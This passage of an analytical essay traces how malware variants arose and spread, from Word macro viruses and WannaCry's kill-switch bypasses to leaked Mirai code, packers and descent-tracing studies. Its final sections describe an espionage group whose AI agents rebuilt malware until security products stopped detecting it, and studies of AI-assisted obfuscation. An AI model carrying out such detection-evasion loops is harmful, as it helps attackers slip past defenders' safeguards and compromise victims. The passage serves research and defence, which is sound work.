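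The damage was heritable, because a corrupted macro that still worked copied its corrupted text. But Muttik counted variants rather than infections, and Npad was so common that Word had many opportunities to damage it. Many variants would therefore have appeared even if none spread better than the original.

Some of the damage probably delayed removal. If the corrupted part contained a scanner's signature, the scanner would miss the virus. A more careful program, which checked every byte before attempting a repair, could not distinguish random corruption from a new payload, so according to Chess it often had to skip the repair and ask the user to send in a sample. Even a damaged comment could therefore protect a virus for a while. Developers could reduce the risk of missing a virus by searching for the code that did the copying, because a virus could not work without it.

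Such corruption was very rare in Office 97. Muttik writes that by then, most new variants of viruses in circulation came from users who edited the macros by hand. Some of these users were trying to disable the virus, but the edited version could usually still spread.

### Macros lost and taken

A macro virus could also lose whole macros. The virus Rapi stored seven in each infected document, but a bug kept it from copying some of them when the user chose the ordinary Save command. The reduced virus soon lost more, until each document held only three. This form copied itself without further losses.

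The three-macro form of Rapi would have become more common even if it spread no better than the full form, because the fault turned full copies into three-macro ones and the change was never reversed. Showing whether selection also played a part would require comparing how fast the two forms spread.

In the case of the virus DZT, antivirus software itself created a new strain. DZT consisted of two macros, either of which could spread alone. Bontchev explains how a removal program could separate them:

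1. The Concept virus infects Word's global template.
2. DZT infects the same template and replaces one of Concept's macros with its own macro of the same name.
3. A removal program that knows Concept but not DZT deletes all the macros with Concept's names, including the one that belongs to DZT.

DZT's other macro kept spreading as a new strain, DZT.B. Chess considered a widely used scanner that recognised only one of DZT's two macros. A copy that had accidentally lost that macro would escape detection and spread better than the full virus until the developers updated the scanner. This would be natural selection by a scanner, but Chess raised it only as a possibility and reported no instance.

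Viruses could gain macros too. Most copied their macros by name, so if a different macro had taken one of those names, the virus copied that one instead. Some variants of the Showoff virus contain a macro that came from Rapi. In the next part of his series, Muttik reports many combinations of viruses with ScanProt, a set of macros Microsoft had released to protect users from Concept. The Cebu virus copied every macro it found, so when one of Bontchev's customers installed ScanProt to deal with a Cebu infection, the virus spread ScanProt to all his documents.

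Word 97 stored macro code in modules, and two viruses could merge within a single module. Some merged pairs spread together, while others stopped working because both viruses contained a function with the same name.

Chess also imagined how picking up a macro might help a virus. In his example, one macro spreads the virus when a user opens a document, and another displays a silly message whenever a user closes one in March. Every March, people see the message and remove the virus. If a harmless macro happens to replace the message macro on some computer, the virus spreads from there without the message and outlasts the original. Kaspersky lists eight variants of the Wazzu virus that have no payload, but people may have deleted the payload on purpose.

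The virus CAP comes closest to a real case of this kind. A 14-year-old boy in Venezuela wrote it, and it spread around the world within weeks. He had tried to keep it from picking up other macros. CAP deleted all the macros in a document before infecting it, and it copied only macros that had a percent sign in their description. But when a macro without a description replaced one of CAP's, Word kept the old description, so CAP copied the new macro as if it were its own.

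CAP also took the names of some of its macros from Word's menus, which differed between languages. As a result, it existed in so many combinations that most antivirus products could not remove it properly for months. Bontchev lists this delay among the reasons for CAP's success, along with its ability to work in every language version of Word and the absence of a common macro virus symptom in infected documents. CAP's prevalence is well documented, but it is unknown how much of it was due to the accidental part of the variation.

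### Viruses that Word translated

Microsoft gave Word 97 a new macro language and a converter that automatically translated old macros, including viruses, when a user opened a document. Nobody had designed the translated viruses, but they could run in Word 97, where the originals could not. Their bytes were also so different that the old signatures no longer matched, which gave them an initial advantage over scanners.

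In the final release, Microsoft blocked the translation of some well-known viruses, but earlier test versions lacked this protection. According to *The Macro Virus infestation*, somebody probably opened a document infected with Wazzu in a test version, and the translated virus then spread worldwide.

Few others did as well. About a thousand macro viruses for older versions of Word existed when Office 97 came out, but Bontchev, in *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*, found that by June 1998 only five translated ones were reliably turning up on users' computers. He suggested that Microsoft's protections had worked better than expected and that many organisations had been slow to upgrade, which left translated viruses few computers to run on even if they evaded the old signatures. Viruses with encrypted macros also stopped copying themselves once Word had translated them.

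### Viruses that infected worms

When a worm carries a file virus such as Pinfi, every copy it sends out contains both, so later copies inherit the combination.

Botezatu (2012), in *Virus infects worm by mistake*, reports that the antivirus company Bitdefender searched 10 million files and found 40,000, or 0.4 per cent, in which a virus had infected a worm. In one, the virus Virtob had infected Rimecud, a worm that spread through file-sharing programs, USB drives and instant messages. Virtob's code ran first and then started the worm. The figure describes a collection of files, so it does not show whether infected worms spread better than the same worms without a virus. A news report, *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012), noted that the company had no evidence that a combination was more destructive than the two programs separately.

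An earlier case allows at least a rough comparison. In spring 2002, a variant of CIH began to travel with Klez, then the most active email worm. The antivirus company Symantec told CNET that it was seeing thousands of Klez messages a day, only a handful of which carried CIH (Becker 2002, *Chernobyl virus rides Klez's coattails*). The old virus gained a new way to spread, but Klez may have gained nothing, since almost any antivirus program could detect CIH and a scanner that missed the worm might still have stopped the message.

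Removing the virus can also change the worm. Botezatu describes a hypothetical scanner that removes a virus from an infected worm and leaves a working worm whose file differs slightly from the original. A signature for the original worm might then fail to detect it. Iliopoulos and colleagues also write that worms can escape detection after being disinfected or altered while crossing a network, but they do not estimate how often.

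### WannaCry without its kill switch

The worm WannaCry is much better documented. It appeared on 12 May 2017 and spread to more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It encrypted victims' files and demanded $300 to restore them.

Before doing any of this, WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web domain and continued only if the attempt failed. Its developers may have meant this to detect the simulated environments that analysts use, some of which answer every request. Two British researchers, Marcus Hutchins and Jamie Hankins, registered the domain on the first day of the outbreak. The domain then acted as a kill switch, because any new copy that could reach it stopped.

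WannaCry has no mutation engine, so every copy should be the same file. Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 report from the antivirus company Sophos, shows that this was no longer true. Between October and December 2018, Sophos's software blocked 5,140,172 attempts to place WannaCry on its customers' computers. These involved 12,481 different files:

| Files | Number of files | Share of detections |
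|---|---|---|
| Most common file | 1 | 29% |
| Three most common | 3 | 50.1% |
| Ten most common | 10 | 66.7% |
| All files seen at least 100 times | 476 | 98.8% |
| Files seen fewer than 100 times | 12,005 | 1.2% |

The original file appeared only 40 times, which Mackenzie thought could be the result of testing. Sophos obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8 per cent of the detections. All of these files bypassed the kill switch, and all had a corrupt archive containing the encryption program. When Sophos ran a selection that included the ten most common files, none encrypted anything or displayed a ransom note.

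Both changes could help WannaCry persist. Without the kill switch, it could spread from computers connected to the internet. Without encryption, the owners of those computers had little reason to look for it, as with boot viruses under Windows 3.1. Owners who see a ransom note know about the infection and have to act.

In the epidemic model, bypassing the kill switch raises the birth rate, b, and losing the symptoms lowers the death rate, d. As an invented example, suppose each infected computer infects another every ten days while vulnerable ones are plentiful, so b is 0.1. If ransom notes lead owners to clean half of the infected computers each day, d is 0.5 and the worm dies out. If the infection is silent and owners clean only one in a hundred each day, d is 0.01 and the worm levels off at 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers. In May 2017, WannaCry spread so fast that the ransom notes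 did not stop it. Silent infection would have helped it more later, when fewer unpatched computers were left to infect.

### Who or what changed WannaCry

People changed WannaCry's kill switch. Mackenzie concluded that they had edited individual bytes with a hex editor instead of rebuilding the worm from its source code, so they were probably not its original authors. They had removed or changed the domain name in about half of the files and altered the instructions that handled the result of the check in the rest.

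Some WannaCry variants seem to have lost their ability to encrypt files by accident. In SearchSecurity's *Broken WannaCry variants continuing to spread*, Hutchins blamed unskilled people who had corrupted the file while editing the kill switch. The researcher Matt Suiche, who examined an early example in *WannaCry* (2017), also thought the damage was a mistake and expected the attackers to correct it. If Hutchins and Suiche were right, people trying to make the worm bypass the kill switch also accidentally made it much harder to notice.

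People are unlikely to have edited all 12,481 files by hand. Mackenzie and his colleague Andrew Brandt told SearchSecurity that most of the files probably differed only in how the archive was damaged. Brandt suggested that some copies had changed because they were not completely transmitted between computers, but said that Sophos had not observed this.

The structure of the file makes his suggestion plausible. By Suiche's figures, the component that contains the archive takes up about 3.5 million of WannaCry's 3.7 million bytes, or 94 per cent. Most random errors would therefore have fallen there, and once the archive no longer worked, further damage to it would not have impaired the worm. Copies could then vary a great deal and still spread, much as copies of Npad did.

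But few of these variants spread widely. The 12,005 rarest files averaged about five detections each. Some may have been too new to have spread far, and others may not have been able to spread at all. WannaCry's files varied, but the number of variants isn't evidence that the small differences between them helped the worm spread.

### Selection or an early start?

The most common file in late 2018 did not emerge from long competition between versions, although Sophos's figures look like selection, in which silent copies without a kill switch replaced the original. Somebody had uploaded an identical file to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, on 14 May 2017, two days after the outbreak began. Suiche examined this file. It could already spread but not encrypt, although Kaspersky had not yet found it on any customer's computer.

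The next two most common files contained the same damaged archive and differed from the first only in how their editors had disabled the kill switch. The archive therefore probably broke once, at the start, and the later versions inherited the damage. Biologists call a similar pattern a founder effect. When a few individuals start a new population, their descendants share their traits, useful or not. The broken archive may have become common simply because it was in the first file that the kill switch could not stop.

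Ignoring the kill switch probably did help. Another altered version of WannaCry, also discovered on 14 May, could still encrypt files but had a kill switch with a new domain name. Suiche registered that domain the same day, and soon reported that this had stopped the new version on about 10,000 machines in 76 countries. Kryptos Logic, the company that employed Hutchins and Hankins, wrote in *WannaCry* (2017), published two weeks after the outbreak, that versions with new domains had hardly spread.

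Testing whether the lack of visible symptoms also helped would require a version that ignored the kill switch and could still encrypt files. Sophos found none among its 2,725 samples. Owners may have noticed and removed such a version, which would be selection against visible symptoms, or nobody may ever have released one.

The first silent version may also have benefited from arriving early. According to Mackenzie, WannaCry skips computers that are already infected. An early version could therefore keep out later ones, including the original, even if it was no better at spreading, and silence would help it stay on each computer longer. However, in its end-of-year review, *WannaCry* (2017), Kryptos Logic interprets the code as attacking vulnerable computers whether or not they are already infected. If that is correct, arriving early gave no such protection.

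The detections are also an imperfect measure of how common each version was. Sophos counted blocked attacks, and one infected computer can attack many others repeatedly, so a file could rank high because it was on a few very active machines in large networks. Sophos blocked another 4.3 million attacks in August 2019, but Mackenzie warned against treating this as growth because the number of customers sending reports had also changed.

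The original WannaCry had not disappeared either. By December 2017, Kryptos Logic had counted about 900 million contacts with the kill-switch domain. A year later, in the same three months that Sophos saw the original file 40 times, Hankins reported more than 17 million contacts in one week from almost 640,000 internet addresses, according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there's an internet outage*. These counts don't give the number of infected machines, because a computer may contact the domain each time it restarts and many computers can share an address. Some contacts may also have come from edited versions that still tried the domain but ignored the result. Even so, the traffic suggests the original was far more common than Sophos's 40 detections imply.

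Part of the discrepancy may come from where Sophos got its data. It received reports only from computers with internet access, and other computers on the same network could usually reach the kill switch too, so the original was least likely to spread where Sophos could observe it. The kill switch also hid the original from computer owners. Kryptos Logic noted that a computer showed no visible effects when WannaCry reached the domain and stopped, so whoever managed it probably assumed it was safe.

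On a network cut off from the internet, the kill switch does not work, and the original WannaCry can spread as freely as the edited versions. Kryptos Logic (2018) warned that such networks were common in industrial settings and that an ordinary fault in a company's network could also start an outbreak. If both kinds of WannaCry were present on an isolated network, they would differ mainly in whether they encrypted files, so comparing their survival would show how much the loss of symptoms helped the worm persist. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

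## How much of the adaptation came from people writing and copying code?

Whoever edited WannaCry's kill switch had only the finished worm to work with. Most malware authors have had more help. They got readable code from magazines, other authors and leaks, and later had programs that wrote or disguised malware for them. A change is author-directed if someone makes it on purpose, either directly or with such a tool. Copying passes on these changes in the same way as accidental ones.

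### Printed code, shared engines and kits

Mark Washburn wrote the polymorphic virus 1260 by modifying an ordinary file virus called Vienna. He worked from a disassembly published by Ralf Burger, which translated Vienna's machine code into instructions a programmer can read. Washburn's virus looked for program files in the same places as Vienna, but he added encryption and a decryptor that varied from copy to copy. Vienna had no simpler mutation engine that selection by scanners could have improved, and Washburn supplied the whole change at once.

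Instructions for writing viruses also spread in print. In April 1988 the Bulgarian magazine *Computer for You* published a translation of a German article about viruses and how to write them. Foreign viruses reached the country a few months later, and young Bulgarian programmers were soon writing their own. One of them was the Dark Avenger. His first virus appeared in early 1989, and he shared the source code of his viruses through bulletin boards.

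The Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine let other authors make a virus polymorphic without knowing how to write an engine. Construction kits went further and wrote the virus itself after the user chose some features. An English group, the Association of Really Cruel Viruses (ARCV), used the Phalcon/Skism Mass Produced Code Generator and made close to 100 viruses in about three months, before Scotland Yard began raiding its members in December 1992. That is roughly one a day from a single group, compared with the three or four new DOS viruses a day that IBM was counting worldwide in 1995. The kit made the group's viruses very similar, so there were far fewer new designs than new viruses.

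### Leaked source code

Later malware writers could start from complete professional programs. Criminals built new malware from the leaked source code of Zeus, which stole banking details, and Babuk, a ransomware program that encrypts victims' files and demands payment. The Zeus code leaked in 2011 and the Babuk code in 2021.

Researchers know most about the descendants of Mirai, which infects routers, cameras and other internet-connected devices. According to *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018), Mirai quickly took over hundreds of thousands of devices and used them in autumn 2016 to flood several well-known targets with traffic. Its source code came out soon after researchers discovered it, and other groups set up their own versions. Analysts can tell many of these apart by their settings, attack methods and the usernames and passwords they try.

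Copying code saves malware authors a lot of work. In *MASCOT*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) collected the source code of 6,032 Windows malware programs from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The programs averaged 5,721 lines, and a standard formula that estimates effort from the number of lines put the average at about 17 person-months. The formula treats copied lines as if the author had written them, so it overstates the work that went into these programs, but it gives some idea of how much work they would have taken without copying.

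### Working out descent from shared code

IBM's researchers were already using shared code to trace descent in the 1990s. Kephart and colleagues searched large collections of viruses for byte sequences shared by every member of a family. This work produced the 20-byte signature that could recognise dozens of viruses, and such signatures also caught previously unseen members of a family. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible 20-byte sequences, so two programmers are very unlikely to produce the same one by chance. They can still produce the same one by using the same compiler or library, which is one reason to pick sequences that legitimate programs rarely contain.

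The IBM group also trained a neural network to look for several patterns of three to five bytes each that perform tasks a virus needs to infect files. These patterns could reveal an unknown virus, but they are weaker evidence of descent, because two programmers who want the same result may independently write the same few instructions.

Later studies compared whole programs. Cozzi, Vervier and colleagues (2020), in *The tangled genealogy of IoT malware*, reconstructed the descent of more than 93,000 IoT malware files that people had submitted to VirusTotal over three and a half years. Cozzi (2020), in *Binary Analysis for Linux and IoT Malware*, his doctoral thesis, describes how they did it:

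1. They removed library code. About 94 per cent of the files contained their own copies of standard functions, which would have made unrelated programs look alike.
2. They compared the remaining code one function at a time, with a tool that scores the similarity of two functions from 0 to 1. The more functions two files had with scores above 0.5, the more closely related they counted as.
3. They compared each file only with its likely relatives. The 36,574 files for one type of processor alone form about 669 million pairs, but this shortcut reduced the work for the whole collection to 18.7 million comparisons.
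4. They linked the files into a tree with the smallest possible total difference between neighbours.

About half of the files still contained their original function names. Cozzi searched for these names online and found source code for many of the programs. One Russian website had the source code of 76 variants of the Gafgyt family and 50 of Mirai.

Three families dominated the collection, and the source code of all three was available online:

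| Family | Possible strains | Strains confirmed from source code | Average time a strain kept appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gafgyt | 1,428 | 140 | 283 days |
| Mirai | 386 | 57 | 103 days |
| Tsunami | 210 | 27 | 422 days |

The first column counts every distinct set of function names as a strain, so a misread name could add a strain that never existed. The second counts only strains whose source code Cozzi found, so it must miss others. Even so, no other family had more than 48 possible strains. Cozzi attributes the difference to the public source code, which is plausible, though successful malware would probably attract imitators anyway.

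Few authors used the leaked code unchanged. Half of the files matched the collected source code at least in part, but only 740 matched it completely.

Li and colleagues compared source code directly, which avoids errors in reading machine code. They analysed the programs written in C and C++, together with those in MalSource, an older collection of 456 programs going back to 1975. Their tool reduces each function to a count of its structural elements, such as conditions, loops and assignments, so renaming variables does not hide a copy. Code from viruses and worms written around 2000 kept reappearing for more than two decades, often in other kinds of malware. XOR-USB, from 2009, supplied code to an email-monitoring program in 2010, several botnets in 2016 and another program in 2021.

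Shared mistakes can be good evidence that one program's code was copied from another. Li and colleagues examined the 20 programs that took the most code from the worm Mydoom. Thirteen of them, or 65 per cent, contained an error in which a program measures the size of a memory address instead of the data stored there, compared with only 7 per cent of all the C and C++ programs. The people who copied Mydoom presumably wanted its functions and copied the error along with them, so a trait can become common in a family of malware without helping that family.

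The malware on GitHub is not a random sample of all malware, though. Most of the programs date from 2014 or later, and many criminals keep their code private. Some of the published programs may also never have infected anyone.

### Code with more than one parent

A family tree whose branches split and never rejoin suits a virus whose copies change slowly on their own, but a programmer can combine parts from several sources. If program C contains 25 functions from program A and 15 from program B, the tree will place C beside A and won't show the code it took from B.

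*MalTree* (Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering, 2026) builds such a tree from 103,883 files in 538 families. It describes each file with a list of numbers based on the file's structure, its behaviour and an image made from its bytes, and treats the distance between two lists as a measure of how far the files have diverged. Its simplest method joins the two closest files, treats them as one group, and repeats this until every file is in a single tree. Another method allows for some families changing faster than others.

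To test the tree, the researchers checked whether the file it placed earlier in each neighbouring pair had also reached VirusTotal first. This held for 87 per cent of pairs in the best version, compared with about 50 per cent for a random order. That version started the tree from the oldest file, and with an arbitrary starting point the figure was 81 per cent. The tree clearly captures something about order in time, but the test can't establish who copied from whom.

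Mirai has 37 functions for attacking targets, scanning for new devices and shutting down other programs. The botnet MooBot contains 14 of them, including all the attack functions, and adds new attacks. Its author evidently extended a copy of Mirai's source code. Another botnet, Bashlite, shares only scanning and shutdown functions with Mirai, because Mirai's authors borrowed Bashlite's scanner. Yet Amalan and colleagues list both as descendants of Mirai in their tree, which reverses the direction of the borrowing in Bashlite's case. They also treat Bashlite and Gafgyt as separate families, although many researchers use the two names for the same one.

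Overall similarity can also understate how closely two programs are related. When Amalan and colleagues compared all the function names that programs import or export, Mirai and MooBot had only 4 per cent in common, because they had been built with different standard libraries, whose names far outnumbered the inherited ones. The method must also connect every family to some other, so it linked Mirai to the ransomware Conti, though the two share no distinctive functions. Amalan and colleagues suggest networks, in which branches can merge, as a better model, but these are hard to compute for so many files.

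Borrowing also makes the family names that antivirus products assign less reliable as a guide to ancestry. Cozzi found 189 functions shared by Gafgyt and Tsunami, 115 by Gafgyt and Mirai, and 63 by Mirai and Tsunami. When one version of Tsunami borrowed some functions from Mirai, many products labelled several of its files as Gafgyt.

### Taking the engine out of the virus

A virus that uses a mutation engine has to contain it, so anyone who obtains a copy of the virus can study the engine. Malware writers later avoided this by keeping the tools that change the code on their own computers.

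The most common such tool is a packer, which compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a routine that restores it in memory. Legitimate developers use packers to make programs smaller or harder to copy. A malware author can pack the same program again with a different key or packer, and the new file will share few bytes with the last one.

A server can automatically repack malware each time somebody downloads it, so every victim may receive a file that nobody else has. The program inside can stay the same for weeks. Antivirus developers can unpack it in an emulator, as they did with polymorphic viruses. But they see only the files that the server produces, so they can't take the packing engine apart to find its rarer forms, and the operator can replace the engine at any time. Much malware can also download updates, which lets an operator replace a version that scanners recognise without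 infecting the computer again.

The repackaged program is often a trojan, which doesn't copy itself, so a file that escapes a scanner has no offspring to inherit its appearance. The next victim's file also comes from the server, so the heritability between files, as used in the breeder's equation, is zero. The packer that produces the most successful files will last only if the operator notices and keeps using it.

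In *The Polymorphism Maze*, Vitale, Aonzo and colleagues tried to measure how much of the variety in malware comes from packing. They compared 66,160 Windows files from 743 families. Tools that recognise known packers found them in 24 to 37 per cent of the files. A machine-learning classifier, which can also detect unfamiliar packers but raises more false alarms, flagged 84 per cent as packed. The true figure is probably between the two.

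Packing alone did not explain the differences. Vitale and colleagues divided each file into 12 components, such as its headers, code and embedded images. In 454 families, no component generally stayed the same, but the files in these families were hardly more likely to be packed than those in the other 289 families.

Some malware authors made only very small changes. Files in the Bebloh family differed only in the version numbers in a header, and files in another family differed only in a 32-character string, probably an identifier. Any such change gives a file a new hash, which defeats a scanner that checks hashes against a list, but not one that searches for a signature in the code.

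### Files seen only once

In 2021, 86.3 per cent of the malware that the antivirus company Webroot encountered was unique to one PC, according to Carbonite's *2022 BrightCloud Threat Report* (2022). The figures for 2019 and 2020 were almost the same. Vumetric's *Researchers observed a 125% increase in malware targeting Windows 7* (2020) cites 93.6 per cent from an earlier Webroot report, perhaps because Webroot counted differently then.

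The pattern continued in 2024. OpenText (2025), which owns Webroot, found that 11.6 per cent of that year's malware variants appeared on a handful of PCs and 1.7 per cent on 11 to 100, so at most 86.7 per cent appeared on only one.

These are shares of files, and shares of infections can be very different. Suppose the files found on a "handful" of PCs were on five each on average, those in the next group were on 50 on average, and the rest were on one each. Then 1,000 files would account for 867 infections from the files on one PC, 580 from the "handful" group and 850 from the group averaging 50. The files found on only one PC would make up 87 per cent of all files but 38 per cent of infections. WannaCry was a more extreme case, with the rarest 96 per cent of its files producing 1.2 per cent of the detections.

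Most of what antivirus companies count as new is old malware in a new package or with a small update. Li and colleagues cite a count of more than 107 million new malicious or unwanted programs in twelve months, or about 290,000 a day, far more than people could have written.

Vitale and colleagues found several ways one program can become many files. Nearly half of their files had extra data at the end, which Windows ignores when loading the program. Without this data, 18,315 of the 66,160 files were identical to at least one other. In some of these the extra data mattered, since a self-extracting archive keeps its contents there, but in others it only made the file look new.

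Ordinary file viruses also multiply the count of different malicious files. The viruses Gogo and Soulclose do not vary, but each places itself in front of the program it infects, so every infected program becomes a different file. Faults in collecting samples add to the count too. Vitale and colleagues had to discard 80 files labelled Spybot that were the same file cut off at different points.

Counts of malware families can also be wrong. One "family" of 100 files turned out to be files packed with the same commercial packer, Private EXE Protector, and they may have had nothing else in common.

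Iliopoulos and colleagues attributed the more than 700,000 new malicious programs of 2007 to human engineering. They may have been right that people were responsible, but much of that engineering probably consisted of running the same program through a packer many times.

### What the authors wanted

Not all early virus writers cared whether their viruses lasted. Sarah Gordon, a security researcher, publicly asked for a virus to be named after her, and when one was, she used it to contact the Dark Avenger, a Bulgarian virus writer. She later published their exchanges as an interview. Gordon thought his main motive was hatred of Bontchev, a fellow Bulgarian, whom two of his viruses falsely named as their author. Andrew Bissett and Geraldine Shipton emphasised his envy of Westerners with expensive computers. He described himself as a heavy metal fan who wrote viruses to put off doing his job.

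An author like this has some reason to defeat scanners, since doing so humiliates the people who write them. But he may also want an audience. One ARCV virus displayed a message wishing users a happy Christmas from the group, and another displayed a greeting to "Dr Sol", presumably the antivirus developer Alan Solomon. These messages brought the authors recognition, but users who saw them learned that their computers were infected, which probably shortened the viruses' lives.

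Criminals who make money from infected computers have more reason to keep them infected and their owners unaware. They also respond to customers. Many IoT botnets carry out attacks for hire, and Amalan and colleagues found that Gafgyt's functions have names typical of that trade. One name refers to OVH, a hosting company that Mirai attacked in 2016. MooBot's new functions were more attack methods, which would make the botnet more useful to customers but no harder to remove.

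Rival malware authors can also remove malware, so the pressure on the people behind Mirai's variants to resist removal came partly from one another. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, describe how these variants competed for the same vulnerable devices and came to differ in the security holes they used, their defences and the regions where they were common. They tracked two descendants, Hajime and Mozi, for more than eight months and concluded that no single botnet could now represent the rest. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) cites a study by Griffioen and Doerr of how 39 variants infected devices and kept control of them.

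Antivirus software had much less influence on IoT malware, because routers and cameras rarely run it. Only about 7 per cent of the files in Cozzi's collection were packed, well below even the lowest estimate for Windows, and all of those used versions of one well-known packer that he could easily reverse. The comparison is rough, because the two collections come from different years and the researchers detected packers differently, but it is consistent with malware writers disguising their programs mainly where antivirus software will scan them.

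### Malware as culture

Malware that programmers write and share has much in common with recipes, tools and other things people learn from one another, including that people can direct the changes they make to it. A virus author can change whatever a scanner has detected, whereas a mutation for green stems in barnyard grass is no more likely to occur because farmers are pulling up the red ones. Researchers who study cultural evolution call this guided variation. It can produce a resistant strain after a single detection, while blind variation might need many generations and many deleted copies. The author can still guess wrong, as Whale's did by adding so much protection that the virus became conspicuous.

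Programmers can also merge whole programs from separate malware lineages, whereas animals get their genes from parents of their own species and even bacteria usually exchange only small pieces of DNA. Remaiten, for example, combines code from Tsunami and Gafgyt with new features. An improvement in one family can therefore spread to others without the first family displacing them.

A copied technique can outlast each strain that uses it. Confirmed Mirai strains kept appearing on VirusTotal for an average of 103 days, but MooBot and other botnets reused Mirai's attack functions. Cascade was not on IBM's list of the ten most common viruses by 1995, but many packers still use its basic encryption method.

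### Authors as a means of reproduction

Malware might also depend on programmers the way flowers depend on bees to carry their pollen. Flowers that attract more bees leave more seeds. Similarly, code that programmers find useful gets copied, and its copies inherit whatever made it useful. In this view, the programmer is simply how the code reproduces. Some malware can reproduce only this way. *Tracking the IoT botnet's bloodline* describes a botnet program that lacks the usual functions for spreading and accepts only six commands.

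Copying malware code can fairly be described as artificial selection, because programmers chose Mirai's code over that of other botnets and its descendants inherited working attack functions. Darwin described much the same kind of selection in his example of a man who keeps pointers and breeds from his best dogs.

The comparison between people who copy viruses and bees that carry pollen is less convincing as an account of where the changes came from. Bees don't deliberately alter the pollen they carry, but Washburn added a mutation engine to Vienna, and MooBot's author added attacks that Mirai had lacked. Even if we define the virus's reproductive system to include a programmer who studies scanners and designs ways around them, most of the adaptation would take place in that programmer's thinking and would still be deliberate.

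Code that programmers want to copy is not necessarily hard to remove. Programmers copied the IoT families with the most known descendants because the code was public and worked. These families were mostly unpacked, and many of their files still contained the function names that helped Cozzi trace them.

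## What changes when software does the rewriting and testing?

Washburn added an engine to Vienna, and whoever edited WannaCry disabled its kill switch by hand. Each had to decide what to change and check whether the result worked, which can take a person hours to months. Software can now do much of this, including checking whether a scanner still recognises the new version. Antivirus developers automated their side of the contest first.

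### IBM's decoys

In 1997, Kephart and colleagues thought that people could still respond to viruses quickly enough. They expected this to change once mail programs and other software could send and open files without anyone's involvement. Their laboratory therefore built a prototype that derived cures automatically:

1. A monitoring program on each PC looked for suspicious behaviour, unexpected changes to programs and family signatures. It sent a copy of any suspect program over the network to a central computer.
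2. A test machine ran the suspect program and tried to lure the virus into decoy programs by running them, copying them and writing to them. A successful virus has to infect programs that people use often, so this activity drew it out.
3. Other software analysed the infected decoys, extracted a signature and worked out how to remove the virus.
4. The central computer sent this cure to the infected PC and to its neighbours on the network, which checked themselves immediately.

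The analysis typically took less than five minutes. The fourth step automated the "kill signal" that Kephart and White had described in well-protected companies. The method depended on the decoys, though, and a virus like ACG, which often copied itself only on certain days, might not have infected them.

The same article describes a defence that used blind variation followed by selection. Stephanie Forrest of the University of New Mexico and her collaborators had a program generate signatures at random, without reference to any virus. It discarded every signature that matched software already on the computer, because those would have caused false alarms, and kept the rest. If one of the remaining signatures later turned up in a program, something had changed that program, but it took further analysis to tell whether a virus was responsible.

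A cure could be slow to arrive even when analysis was quick. Swimmer (2008), in *Blended malware defence*, called it a well-known problem that obtaining a sample, analysing it and distributing the update could still take much longer than the malware took to spread. Attackers had automated some of their work too, and Fortune (2009) reported that each visitor to a malicious website might receive a slightly different file. But software can make every file different without using any information about which ones scanners detect.

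### Early searches for undetected versions

Academic researchers added that missing information in laboratory experiments. In 2006, Gunes Kayacik and colleagues used genetic programming, the kind of search Zellome used to find its decryptor, to vary a piece of attack code so that signature-based detectors would miss it. All the resulting attacks got past Snort, a widely used detector of network attacks.

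In 2018, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program to disguise malicious Windows files, rewarding it when a machine-learning detector no longer classed a file as malicious. The program chose among changes that leave a file working as before. Its success rate varied considerably between collections of malware. Retraining the detector on files that had evaded it made later attempts less successful.

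### An espionage group's rebuilding loop

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group that connected rewriting to testing in real operations. Anthropic develops Claude, a language model, which is a program that can write prose and code after being trained on large amounts of text. An AI agent is a language model that can also run commands, examine the results and choose its next step.

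Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and considers its identification consistent with public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, a name for hackers associated with the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its tools included two families of Windows malware and a program that stole passwords from web browsers.

The group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware, and they were meant to repeat this until the products no longer detected it. The group then put the new version on temporary servers, from which victims' computers downloaded it.

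People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. According to Anthropic, they otherwise intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

Anthropic's account does not give the number of rebuilds, how long each took, what share escaped detection or for how long. Anthropic writes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", bypass traditional detections faster than defenders can develop them. The case shows that the group ran a loop of rebuilding and testing, but not that it outpaced antivirus companies. Some of the group's malware also kept victims' computers from receiving new signatures, so even if it had survived there for months, rebuilding might not have been the reason.

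### Variation, selection and inheritance in the loop

The loop contains all three parts of Lewontin's scheme, although no virus has to copy itself. The agents' edits create variation. Selection happens when the agents test versions against security products and reject those the products detect. Each rebuild starts from the previous version, so it inherits everything the agents leave unchanged.

Testing lets a group discard detectable versions before release. Suppose again that one new version in ten escapes a scanner. A virus with a mutation engine loses the other nine after release. A group that tests first discards nine drafts on average before finding one that escapes, so every copy that reaches a victim evades detection, at least initially. It would need more than 20 drafts only about 12 per cent of the time.

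If all the victims receive the same version, a single new signature can catch every copy, as with the invented virus in the breeder's equation example, which nearly always kept its parent's form. GTG-20006's agents could replace the whole version, so the family could persist without any single version lasting.

Darwin would probably have called this methodical selection, since the group set its standard in advance. The security products supplied the verdicts, as a scanner does when it deletes a virus, but the agents acted on those verdicts on the group's behalf. The changes were also author-directed.

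### AI-written malware on real computers

Many of the attackers Anthropic catches use AI to disguise malware. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 65 per cent had used AI for obfuscation (making files harder to recognise or understand), and 84 per cent had used it to evade defences in some way. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, had used it to move between machines inside a network.

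The three researchers chose accounts whose activities they could describe in detail, so these shares may not apply to attackers in general. A request for help with a disguise also doesn't show that the disguise worked.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malicious files connected with AI in some way for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). It found only 12 of them, about 3 per cent, on customers' computers outside test systems. The company's products detected all 12 with existing methods, such as monitoring behaviour and running files in an isolated environment.

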